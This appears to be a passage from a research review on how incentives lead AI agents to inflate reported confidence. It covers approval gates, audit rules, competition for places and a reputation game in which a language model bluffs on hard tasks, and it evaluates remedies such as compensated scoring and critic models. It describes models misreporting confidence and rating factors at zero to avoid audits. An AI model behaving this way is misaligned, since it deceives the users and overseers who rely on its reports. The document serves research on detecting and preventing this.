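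This works only if the incentive to inflate is small enough. With a w_A of 0.05, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.02, which no report can reach. Even if the overseer requires a report of 1, agents with a true chance of 0.776 or more will report 1. The overseer also has to know the weights, and the task reward has to be the same for every task, because an agent with more to gain will exaggerate more.

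Overseers can also look for inflation by comparing reports with results. If Δ is the gap between reported confidence and the true success rate, a simple test that wrongly flags an honest agent 5% of the time and misses inflation 5% of the time needs about 6/Δ² observations. This is about 600 for a gap of 0.1 and 9,600 for the gap of 0.025 under the linear gate. In the threshold example, if true chances are spread evenly between 0.576 and 0.8, actions with a report of exactly 0.8 succeed about 69% of the time, and the test needs about 480 of them. Reports of 1 are easier to check, because a single failure disproves them. If the true chance is 0.8, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure within 14 attempts.

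An agent that deals with the same overseer repeatedly may also hold back to protect its reputation, which this single-decision model leaves out.

### Selecting reports that pass the gate

To test these predictions, Lovén and colleagues used Best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws N responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Qwen-2.5-7B attempted 40 arithmetic problems, 30 factual questions and 30 programming tasks. The researchers drew 32 responses to each task in each of five runs, for a total of 16,000. A program then selected responses by

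−w_C (r − y)² + w_A · (1 if r is at or above the threshold, otherwise 0),

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They tried six values of N, six ratios of w_A to w_C, three thresholds and five runs, which makes 540 configurations.

The researchers calculated the confidence r as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens, or pieces of words, in its response. They used this instead of the model's stated confidence. When asked for a number, the model claimed certainty in 93% of the selected responses and 95% confidence in the rest.

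All five of their predictions held:

- Without a bonus for passing the gate, choosing the best of 32 responses halved the Brier loss, from about 0.55 to 0.27.
- With w_A at four times w_C, the loss was 41% higher than without the bonus.
- Inflation tended to rise with w_A, then levelled off.
- Reports bunched just above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, 65.8% of the selected reports on tasks below the model's competence lay between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% without selection.
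- Inflation was much greater on tasks where the model's success rate was below the threshold.

The last result is weak evidence for the theory, because it also appeared when the program selected responses at random. The model's token probabilities were already too high on hard tasks. But the bunching disappeared under random selection, so the scoring caused it. Even with the largest bonus, the Brier loss stayed lower than with no selection, because the program had the right answers and could use them to pick better responses.

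The same five tests gave significant results on gemma2:9b and yi:9b, models of similar size from other developers, though the rise in inflation with w_A was less clear. The researchers fixed the replication plan in advance. In the main experiment, they revised two of the five tests, and they disclose both the original and revised versions.

These experiments provide little evidence about what a model would learn, because nobody trained the model or told it about the gate. The program applied the payoff formula to finished responses, so it was bound to favour reports above the threshold whenever the model produced some. The results do show that ordinary responses vary enough in confidence for selection to have a large effect, which matters for developers who use Best-of-N in their products.

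Training may not lead an agent to inflate its report, even when doing so would raise its expected score. With a sharp threshold, a small exaggeration that falls short of it, such as reporting 0.71 when the true chance is 0.7, slightly lowers the score without gaining approval. But reports vary during reinforcement learning, some may happen to be high enough for approval, and training makes the higher-scoring reports more likely. Lovén and colleagues prove that this pushes an honest agent's average report upwards if reports vary around their mean with symmetric, unbounded noise, such as a normal distribution. Real reports can't go below 0 or above 1, and in one of their examples those limits reverse the result. With a true chance of 0.2, a threshold of 0.7 and w_C set to 1, inflation raises the expected score whenever w_A is above 0.25. Yet if reports have a spread of 0.15 and are cut off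 at 0 and 1, training pushes an honest agent's average report down unless w_A is at least about 7.6.

A direct test would add 0.05 to Damani and colleagues' reward, which combines correctness with a Brier penalty, whenever the model reports confidence of at least 0.8. If the trained model's reports bunched at 0.8 on questions it answered correctly 60% to 80% of the time, that would be much stronger evidence.

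### When a decision affects what the overseer can check

The conflict between scores and decisions predates language models. In decision scoring, a decision-maker asks an expert how likely each option is to succeed, picks one, and scores the expert on the result. Suppose treatment A works with probability 0.6 and treatment B with probability 0.1. The decision-maker picks the treatment with the higher reported probability and can score only that forecast, because nobody finds out how the other treatment would have done. An honest expert expects a Brier loss of 0.24, because A's outcome is hard to predict. An expert who reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B gets the decision-maker to pick B and expects a loss of only 0.09, so the expert can expect a better score by steering the patient to the worse treatment.

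As Lovén and colleagues recount, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this kind of problem arises with every strictly proper scoring rule when it is combined with such a decision rule. Chen and colleagues described a solution in 2014. The decision-maker picks at random, gives every option some chance, and divides the score by the probability of the option picked. For example, they might choose the treatment with the higher report 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, and multiply the loss by 20 when they choose the one with the lower report. On average, each forecast then counts equally whatever the expert reports, so honesty is optimal again. The drawback is that 5% of patients get the treatment that looks worse.

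This workaround helps less with an approval gate because the agent gains from approval itself, whereas the expert cares only about the score, which the decision-maker can rescale. If the overseer approves 95% of reports at or above 0.8 and 5% of those below, agents with a true chance above 0.588 still gain from inflating their reports, compared with 0.576 under a strict threshold.

Random approval would still solve another problem, which the trilemma model avoids by assuming that the overseer can score every report. An overseer who refuses an action often can't learn whether it would have worked. If the overseer uses Brier loss to score only approved actions, an agent with a true chance of 0.9 expects to lose 0.09 from the score and gain 0.05 from approval. It does better to report something below the 0.8 threshold and avoid being scored. Adding 1 to the score of every approved action reverses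 this incentive, and then every agent below the threshold gains by inflating its report. Adding a constant has no effect on incentives when the overseer scores every report.

An overseer who checks some reports more than others can create the same problem. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a model that answers a question and rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. To test a part, an auditor changes it three times, leaving the other parts as they were, and records how often the answer changes. The Brier penalty compares the model's rating with that frequency. The auditor can't test every part, so a natural rule is to test the parts the model rates as important.

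Under this rule, a model can avoid penalties by rating every part at 0, because the auditor then tests nothing. Suppose there are two parts, changing either one alters the answer half the time, and the auditor can test one of them three times. Even an honest rating of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.083, because three tests give only a rough estimate of the true frequency.

Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving part of the budget for tests that don't depend on the ratings. They calculated the best ratings for an ideal agent, using data from five language models on four benchmarks. When tests followed the ratings, the agent rated 36.9% of the parts at 0 to avoid tests. With 10% of the budget reserved, it was truthful about 98% of the time. The share needed depends on how noisy the tests are. In the example with two parts, their formula gives a share of 25%, and with only 10% reserved the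 model would still do better by rating everything at 0.

They then asked the five models to choose from a list of possible ratings. When the prompt showed the expected reward for each option, the models almost always chose to hide everything under the first rule and to be truthful when tests didn't depend on the ratings. When the prompt described only the rule, they chose the truthful option much less often, even where it had the highest expected reward. The prompt with rewards told the models to pick the highest one, so the first result shows only that they can read a table of rewards and will misreport when that earns more. The second result suggests that these models, from 2026, did not reliably work out an indirect incentive for themselves.

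### Competing for a few places

Some systems combine the work of several agents and let only the most confident ones influence the result. The confidence an agent needs to be included then depends on what the others report, and an agent that exaggerates can displace a better one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, show that a Brier penalty fails here for the same reason as before. If being included is worth b to the agent and the penalty has weight η, the agent benefits from exaggerating its confidence by d to be included whenever b is greater than ηd².

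The simplest repair is to take back the benefit. The platform charges each agent that gets a place exactly what the place is worth to it. The agent then has nothing to gain from selection, and the Brier score makes honesty optimal. This method, compensated scoring, dates from 2011. Zhou and colleagues' Audited Pivot Scoring adds two payments, so it has four parts:

1. The platform takes back the benefit of the place, as in compensated scoring.
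2. An agent with a place earns the value of that place if its contribution turns out to be right.
3. It pays for what the other agents lose by its presence, calculated from their reports. With a single place, this is the next-highest report times the value of the place, much as the winner of a second-price auction pays the second-highest bid.
4. Every agent receives a Brier score for its report, whether or not it gets a place.

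Suppose there is one place, worth 1 point, and three agents believe that their contributions are right with probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. If all three report honestly, the first agent gets the place. It expects to earn 0.7 and loses 0.6 for displacing the second, so it gains 0.1 in expectation. If the second agent instead reports 0.75, it gets the place and expects to earn 0.6, but loses 0.7 for displacing the first. The lie also adds 0.0225 to its expected Brier loss, so with η = 1 it leaves the agent 0.1225 worse off in expectation. Under compensated scoring, the same lie would leave it only 0.0225 worse off.

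The platform needs to audit only a random sample of contributions. The sample doesn't depend on the reports and includes agents without a place. The platform divides the outcome-based payments by the probability of an audit, which keeps the average payment the same but makes individual payments vary more. With audits 10% of the time, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing in one test and 30 times as high in another. Zhou and colleagues prove that an honest report is strictly better than any other for an agent that cares about its average payment in the current round.

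They tested the problem and the repair on 200 web-search queries. Six agents, built on Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, competed for two places on each query. Each agent first reported its confidence with no incentive, then reported it again under one of several rules. The last column of the table covers only agents whose first report was too low for a place, and gives the share whose second report was high enough.

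| What the report earned | Payoffs shown | Average change from first report | Crossed the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 0.185 | 0% |
| A place | No | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| A place and a Brier score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% |
| A place and a Brier score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Compensated scoring | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% |

The models exaggerated their confidence when high reports won places, even without a payoff table. The incentive was easier to see than in Zhang and colleagues' study, where a model had to work out that low ratings would lead to fewer tests. With a Brier score added, the average change was slightly larger than the change caused by asking again, but about half of the agents still crossed the cut-off. An agent just below the cut-off can cross it with a small exaggeration.

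In the last three rows, the models could see their first report and a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible new one. Those rows therefore test whether models report honestly when they can see that honesty has the highest expected payoff. They mostly did, and compensation accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On 92.5% of queries, compensated scoring gave the two places to the same agents, in the same order, as the first reports did. For Audited Pivot Scoring, the figure was 85.5%.

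The extra payments helped more when agents misjudged their payoffs. Zhou and colleagues replaced the models' choices with a program that picked the report with the highest estimated payoff. With exact estimates, compensated scoring and Audited Pivot Scoring both worked perfectly. With a moderate level of error, 18.6% of choices changed who got a place under compensated scoring, compared with 11.2% under Audited Pivot Scoring. The larger payments may explain some of that gap, but compensated scoring's rate was still 17.2% when the researchers scaled up its payments to match.

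The program also simulated six specialist agents diagnosing 50 database faults, with room to pursue only two diagnoses. Honest reports under Audited Pivot Scoring led to success in 90.7% of cases, compared with 62.7% under a Brier score with no compensation. These figures show how much inflated confidence can lower a system's success rate if every agent takes full advantage of it, but not how often real models would do so.

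The same payments could repair a single approval gate. The overseer can treat refusal as a rival that reported 0.8. An approved agent would give up its 0.05 benefit, earn 1 point for success and lose 0.8, so approval would be worth p − 0.8 on average, where p is its true chance of success. The agent would then want approval exactly when the overseer wants to give it. Even if the overseer forgot to take back the 0.05, only agents with a true chance above 0.752 would gain by inflating their reports, compared with 0.576 without the payments.

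Audited Pivot Scoring requires knowing how much an agent gains from being selected, in the same units as its payments. When the estimated benefit was off by 5%, the method selected the same agents in the same order as honest reports on only 46.5% of queries, which was still more than the roughly 15% under compensated scoring. The method also assumes that agents don't collude, don't plan for later rounds and can't change their contributions to suit the rule. A payment affects a language model only if it is part of the model's training or instructions. Zhou and colleagues put the payoffs in prompts and did not train models on them.

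### Fixed limits and separate critics

Lovén and colleagues propose two other remedies, *commitment* and *role separation*. Both keep the agent helpful and calibrated but reduce its autonomy, so neither contradicts the theorem.

Under commitment, the overseer decides in advance which actions the agent may take in which situations. The agent acts alone only if the best action is permitted and its chance of success is above the threshold. It passes everything else to a person or a stronger system, which carries out the best action. Handing over the difficult tasks loses nothing as long as that person or system is competent.

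The weakness is enforcement. Lovén and colleagues assume that something blocks any departure from the agreed policy, including a false report, and acknowledge that the agent's incentives alone would not ensure this. But an overseer who could block every false report would already know the true chance of success and wouldn't need the report. The list of permitted actions is easier to enforce, because the overseer can see what the agent is trying to do. An owner could allow restarts only on pumps with a recent inspection, whatever the agent says about the seal. Because such a rule doesn't depend on what only the agent knows, it will also stop some safe restarts.

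Role separation uses one model, the actor, to choose the action and another, the critic, to report its chance of success to the gate. Training rewards the critic only for accuracy, so it gains nothing when an action is approved and has no incentive to inflate its report. Honest reporting therefore needs no enforcement. If the critic rejects an action, the system loses whatever that action would have earned, unless it also has a delegate.

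The critic needs as much information about the action as the actor has. Small errors in the critic's estimates matter more for safety than for calibration. If the errors are typically of size σ, the share of tasks wrongly approved grows in proportion to σ, while the Brier loss grows only with σ². Typical errors of 0.05 add just 0.0025 to the Brier loss, but the critic can easily approve an action with a true chance of 0.77.

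Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether critics can be this accurate. A predictor that Damani and colleagues trained separately was well calibrated on one set of questions, but the untrained reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study were greatly overconfident about finished code.

Separating the actor from the critic stops the actor from inflating the report, but if its training rewards approval, the actor can still learn to produce work that the critic overrates. Lovén and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the actor always chooses the most rewarding action. Lang and colleagues' example of an agent that hides error messages from its rater shows how that assumption could fail. To guard against such overrating, developers would have to keep retraining the critic on the actor's latest work, using results that they had checked independently of both models.

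## Reporting confidence to a user who decides whether to delegate

An overseer who sets an approval threshold may also be able to score the agent's reports, but a customer who pays for an AI service usually can't. If the agent exaggerates, her main remedy is to stop using it, so only concern for its reputation discourages the agent from exaggerating. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) works out how much this concern restrains the agent and tests a language model in the agent's position.

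### A fee for every delegated task

A user and an AI agent play the game over two rounds. In each round the user has a task worth 1 point to her once it is done. She can do it herself, which always works but takes 0.5 points of effort, or she can pay the agent a fee of 0.1 to try. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. The experiment uses these values, but the theory allows others.

If the user thinks the agent will succeed with probability p, delegating is worth p − 0.1 to her and doing the task herself is worth 0.5, so she delegates when p is above 0.6. In general, with a reward r, an effort e and a fee c, the threshold is 1 − (e − c)/r.

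Each task is either easy or hard for the agent, which succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. Only the agent knows which kind a task is. It reports either high or low confidence to the user, who then decides whether to delegate.

The user is also unsure of two lasting facts about the agent, its honesty and its ability. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one sends whatever report will earn it the most in fees. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. The user starts with a probability h that the agent is honest and a probability μ that it is able, and updates both by Bayes' rule. She sees whether the agent succeeds at a task only if she delegates it. When she does the task herself, she learns only from the report.

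A single success can raise the user's belief in the agent's ability and lower her belief in its honesty. Suppose h and μ are both 0.5 and every strategic agent always reports high confidence. If the agent reports high confidence and succeeds, her belief in its ability rises to 0.75, but her belief in its honesty falls to 0.46, because strategic agents send that report more often than honest ones do. If it fails after the same report, her belief in its ability falls to 0.36 and her belief in its honesty to 0.13.

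### Why honest reporting breaks down

Suppose the user took every report at face value. She would then believe a task was easy whenever the agent reported high confidence. Since 15% of easy tasks fail whoever attempts them, she would attribute a failure to bad luck and learn nothing about the agent. A strategic agent with a hard task could therefore *bluff* by reporting high confidence, and collect the fee without damaging its reputation. If it truthfully reported low confidence, it would earn no fee and the user would lower her estimate of its ability, because able agents get fewer hard tasks. With h and μ at 0.5, the agent earns a fee in both rounds if it bluffs and in neither if it tells the truth.

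Honest reporting is therefore not an *equilibrium*, meaning a pair of strategies in which each player does as well as possible given the other's strategy. Arghal and colleagues prove this for both rounds. The reason is simpler in the last round because the agent has no future fees to protect. The proof for the first round assumes that the players do not settle on a last-round equilibrium when another would be better for both. Without that assumption, honest reporting can be an equilibrium, but only when the agent earns the same whichever report it sends.

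So the agent's reputation can restrain it only if the user already suspects that it might be bluffing.

### What a failure costs the agent

In the last round, strategic agents report high confidence on every task if the user delegates on high reports alone. She is willing to do that only if easy tasks are common enough compared with bluffs:

P(easy task) / P(strategic agent with a hard task) ≥ (0.6 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.6) = 1.8.

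Arghal and colleagues call the left side the *trust index*. When h and μ are both 0.5, the index is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, so the user delegates. If the index has fallen below 1.8 by the second round, the agent earns nothing in that round.

The agent's incentive in the first round depends on how a delegated task would affect the index. The table gives an example of each of the three kinds of starting reputation, calculated from the paper's formulas for the case where strategic agents always report high confidence.

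| Reputation | h and μ | Index at the start | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.9 and 0.9 | 28 | 33 | 9.2 |
| Fragile | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Exposed | 0.85 and 0.025 | 1.83 | 1.46 | 0.34 |

When a user trusts an agent so much that a failure wouldn't end that trust, the agent has no reputational reason to hold back, so it bluffs on every hard task.

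With a fragile reputation, the choice depends on how much the agent cares about the future. Let δ be the weight it puts on this round's fee and 1 − δ the weight on the next. If strategic agents always bluff, only honest agents ever report low confidence, so a low report secures the next fee. A bluff on a hard task earns the current fee but has an 85% chance of failing and losing the next one. The agent therefore bluffs on every hard task if

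δ > 0.85(1 − δ),

or when δ is above about 0.46. Arghal and colleagues call this the *myopia threshold*. With an exposed reputation, a high report costs the agent the user's trust even if it succeeds, so bluffing every time pays only when δ is above 0.5. Exposed reputations are rare at these payoffs.

An agent with a fragile reputation and a δ below the threshold bluffs on some hard tasks but not all. If it always bluffed, a failure would hurt it too much, and if it never did, a failure would look like bad luck and do it no harm. By the formulas, it bluffs on 65% of hard tasks when h and μ are 0.5, and on 93% when they are 0.7. More patience does not lower these shares. When h and μ are 0.7, a failure leaves the user indifferent about trusting the agent again. She forgives it 61% of the time when δ is 0.25 and 94% of the time when δ is 0.05, because a patient agent needs only a small risk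 of losing the next fee to make a bluff no better than the truth. Real users are unlikely to forgive at exactly these rates, so this part of the theory is harder to apply than the claim that agents with robust reputations bluff.

Earlier models also found that concern for reputation can help or hurt. As Arghal and colleagues recount, Joel Sobel showed in 1985 that an adviser may report more honestly at first to build credibility. In a 2003 model by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, a mechanic's wish to look good can lead customers to stop hiring him. These models treat the adviser's type as a single trait, but here the user judges two traits.

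### Hiding an easy task

Because the user learns the outcome only if she delegates, an agent can avoid a failure on its record by reporting low confidence and letting her do the work. In some earlier models, experts who care only about their reputation advise against action for this reason. In the Confidence Game, an agent that does this gives up a fee and, on an easy task, a probable success.

This can pay only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one. Let a be the share of easy tasks on which strategic agents report high confidence, and b the share of hard ones. The user reads the reports in this backwards way only if

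b − a ≥ h / (1 − h).

Honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks. To reverse the meaning of the report, strategic agents have to make high confidence more common on hard tasks than on easy ones. They can't do this if more than half of all agents are honest, even by reporting high confidence on every hard task and no easy ones. If 30% of agents are honest, for example, strategic agents could reverse the meaning by reporting low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on at least 43% of hard ones.

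Equilibria of this kind exist, and in all of them the agent reports low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some hard ones. They require a user who thinks most agents are strategic but still finds low reports encouraging, so they seem less likely in practice than equilibria where the agent simply overstates its confidence.

### A language model as the agent

Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, in the agent's role for the first round. In the prompt, they gave the model the payoffs, its true chance of success and the user's current beliefs. They also told it that the user updates by Bayes' rule, that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and that it was "STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY" and should maximise its total payoff. For each possible report, the model wrote down its expected payoff in this round and the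 next, then chose a report.

The researchers used 25 combinations of h and μ at each of four values of δ. In each case, they asked about an easy task 20 times and a hard task 20 times, or 4,000 times in all.

The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that the prompt said it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy tasks. Nearly all of its misreports therefore overstated its confidence, and the experiment couldn't test the theory about hidden easy tasks. The next table compares how often the model bluffed on hard tasks with what the theory predicts. The threshold lies between the third and fourth values of δ.

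| Starting reputation | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust (7 cases), measured | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| *Robust, theory* | *1* | *1* | *1* | *1* |
| Fragile (9 cases), measured | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| *Fragile, theory* | *0.57* | *0.57* | *0.57* | *1* |
| Distrusted (9 cases), measured | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

For fragile reputations with δ below the threshold, the model's rates are close to the theoretical rates only on average. The theoretical rates for those nine cases range from 0.14 to 0.93, while the model's were all between 0.52 and 0.62. The model also bluffed more at the highest δ for both fragile and robust reputations, although the theory predicts a rise only for fragile ones. Because the experiment tested only one value of δ above the threshold, it can't show exactly where the rise begins.

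At the highest δ, the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, whether the reputation is robust or fragile. The model bluffed on 71.6%, perhaps because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate. The payoffs it wrote down implied a 67.8% chance that she would delegate after a high report, in cases where she was certain to. With a robust reputation, the next fee was also certain, but the model expected only 44% of it. When its own figures favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. The figures and the choice come from the same response, so this doesn't prove that the figures caused the choice. If they did, a model that predicted users more accurately would bluff more.

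The 56% rate also depends on the prompt. Four other versions gave rates between 62% and 86%. The rate was 83% when the model gave only its report, without stating expected payoffs. Arghal and colleagues discarded the results from a sixth version, which did not say what the user wanted, because the model often assumed that a dishonest agent reports the opposite of the truth.

A larger problem is that the prompt described the model as strategic. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap between what the model knew and what it reported to incentives, but the label could have produced some of it. The cases where the user distrusts the agent support this suspicion. In equilibrium, the user in these cases refuses to delegate regardless of the report, so the agent gains nothing by bluffing, yet the model bluffed on 38% to 53% of hard tasks. This evidence is not conclusive, because in some of these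 cases the user would have trusted agents that bluffed this seldom. Repeating the experiment with the same payoffs but without the label would help separate the effect of the label from that of the incentives.

### Confidence in real answers

In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark and gave its chance of success as a confidence from 0 to 1. Each pair of trials used the same question, once with a plain request and once inside the game. The table covers 1,088 pairs, drawn from 478 questions.

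| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy of answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from inflated reports. Reported confidence rose by 0.035, and the rest of the increase came from a 0.061 fall in accuracy. Arghal and colleagues could not explain this fall. It persisted when they shortened the game prompt, lifted its limit on response length or removed its instruction to reason about the user. Perhaps the game distracted the model from the mathematics. The lower accuracy would also hurt a user, but it isn't strategic misreporting.

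The reports also became much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 1.0, so the model often treated a continuous scale as if it had very few levels.

When the model's plain confidence was below 0.6, it reported 0.6 or higher in the game 65% of the time. Some of that shift may be ordinary variation, because questions picked for an unusually low report tend to get a higher one the next time. Zhou and colleagues accounted for this when they tested agents competing for places, and a payoff still inflated confidence. But their agents had no reputation to protect and no user to persuade, so the result doesn't test the theory of reputation.

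### What misreporting costs the user

When the user delegates an easy task, she earns 0.75 on average, which is 0.25 more than she would by doing it herself. When she delegates a hard one, she earns 0.05, which is 0.45 less, so one bluff cancels the gain from 1.8 easy tasks.

Suppose again that h and μ are 0.5. Half the tasks are then easy, and if every agent were honest, the user would gain 0.125 per task from having the agent. But in a quarter of all tasks, a strategic agent faces a hard task. If it bluffs on 56% of those in the first round and the user believes it, she loses 0.25 × 0.56 × 0.45 = 0.063 per task, or half the gain. If strategic agents bluff every time in the second round, she loses 90% of that round's gain. Over both rounds, she loses about 70% of the total gain.

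Arghal and colleagues made this calculation for all 100 combinations of beliefs and δ, using the model's measured rates. A naive user, who believes every report, loses 68% of the possible gains from delegation. A sophisticated user, who knows how common strategic agents are and how often they bluff, avoids some of this loss by refusing to delegate to agents with weak reputations. But 71% of the loss remains, or about 48 of the 68 percentage points, because she can no longer tell from a high report whether the task is easy. She can only accept or refuse all the high reports from an agent with a given record, and either way she gives up some of the gain. When h is 0.9, she can't avoid 95% of the loss.

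"Beyond recovery" here means a user cannot recover the loss by interpreting the reports better. She might still recover some of it by getting information elsewhere, for example by testing the agent's work or asking a second agent.

The 68% figure also depends on behaviour that nobody measured. The experiment covered only the first round, and the calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second, as the theory predicts. About two thirds of the naive user's loss falls in the second round. In the example with h and μ at 0.5, the total loss would be 50% instead of 70% if the agent bluffed in the second round at the rate measured in the first. The calculation also applies the able agent's rates to less able agents. In a smaller test, when Arghal and colleagues told the model that its ability was low, it bluffed about 11 percentage points less often.

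More able agents do less harm even if they are no more honest, because they have fewer hard tasks to bluff on. When every agent is strategic and none is able, the naive user loses 562% of the possible gain, so she would be much better off without an agent. She loses 36% when all of them are able, and breaks even when 64% are. Above 73%, she does better than a user who knows how often agents bluff but underestimates their ability, because that user refuses too many good offers.

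### Would reputation work better in practice?

Two rounds leave the user little time to learn. Arghal and colleagues argue that the second round can stand for all later rounds, since the agent still has to weigh a fee now against the trust that brings later fees. But over a long relationship the user could check the agent's record. After a high report, tasks succeed 85% of the time if the agent is honest and 71% of the time if it is an able agent that always reports high. After enough delegated tasks she could tell the two agents apart, so a longer game might restrain agents more than this one does.

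The game also pays the agent the same fee whether it succeeds or fails. If the agent earned the fee only for success, bluffing on a hard task in the last round would still earn it 15% of the fee on average, so it would still bluff. If it also had to compensate the user for each failure, a payment above about 18% of the fee would make hard tasks unprofitable in that round. Easy tasks would remain profitable unless the payment was more than five times the fee. Such a contract could restore honest reports in the last round, where reputation has no effect.

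The user in the experiment was a formula that updated its beliefs perfectly and never delegated just to learn about the agent. People may trust an agent for longer than the formula did, or give up on it sooner. *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (Doula, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 180 people could accept an assistant's recommendation or pay to verify it. When participants received feedback after each item and a score for their own decisions, they accepted about half as many wrong recommendations without checking. People's trust therefore depends on what the product shows them. But the assistant did not adapt its reports to earn more, so the study does not show how people and an agent that does adapt would respond to each other.

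Arghal and colleagues tested only one model and no deployed product, and since their paper dates from October 2026, other researchers have had little time to repeat the measurements. In a deployed product, overconfidence alone would not show a strategic motive. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested a coding agent on business software, and the agent almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right. The software returned error messages for faulty code but seldom for bad business decisions, so the agent may not have noticed its mistakes. The agents in Kaddour and colleagues' tests were also overconfident, although they had nothing to gain from it.

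A company could test for strategic inflation in a product by collecting two confidence reports on the same task, one that the user sees before deciding whether to delegate and one that doesn't affect the decision. If the two consistently differed by more than two reports of the same kind do, that would suggest that the chance of being given the task affects what the agent reports. To check the accuracy of low reports as well, the company would have to let the agent attempt a random sample of the tasks that users chose not to delegate.
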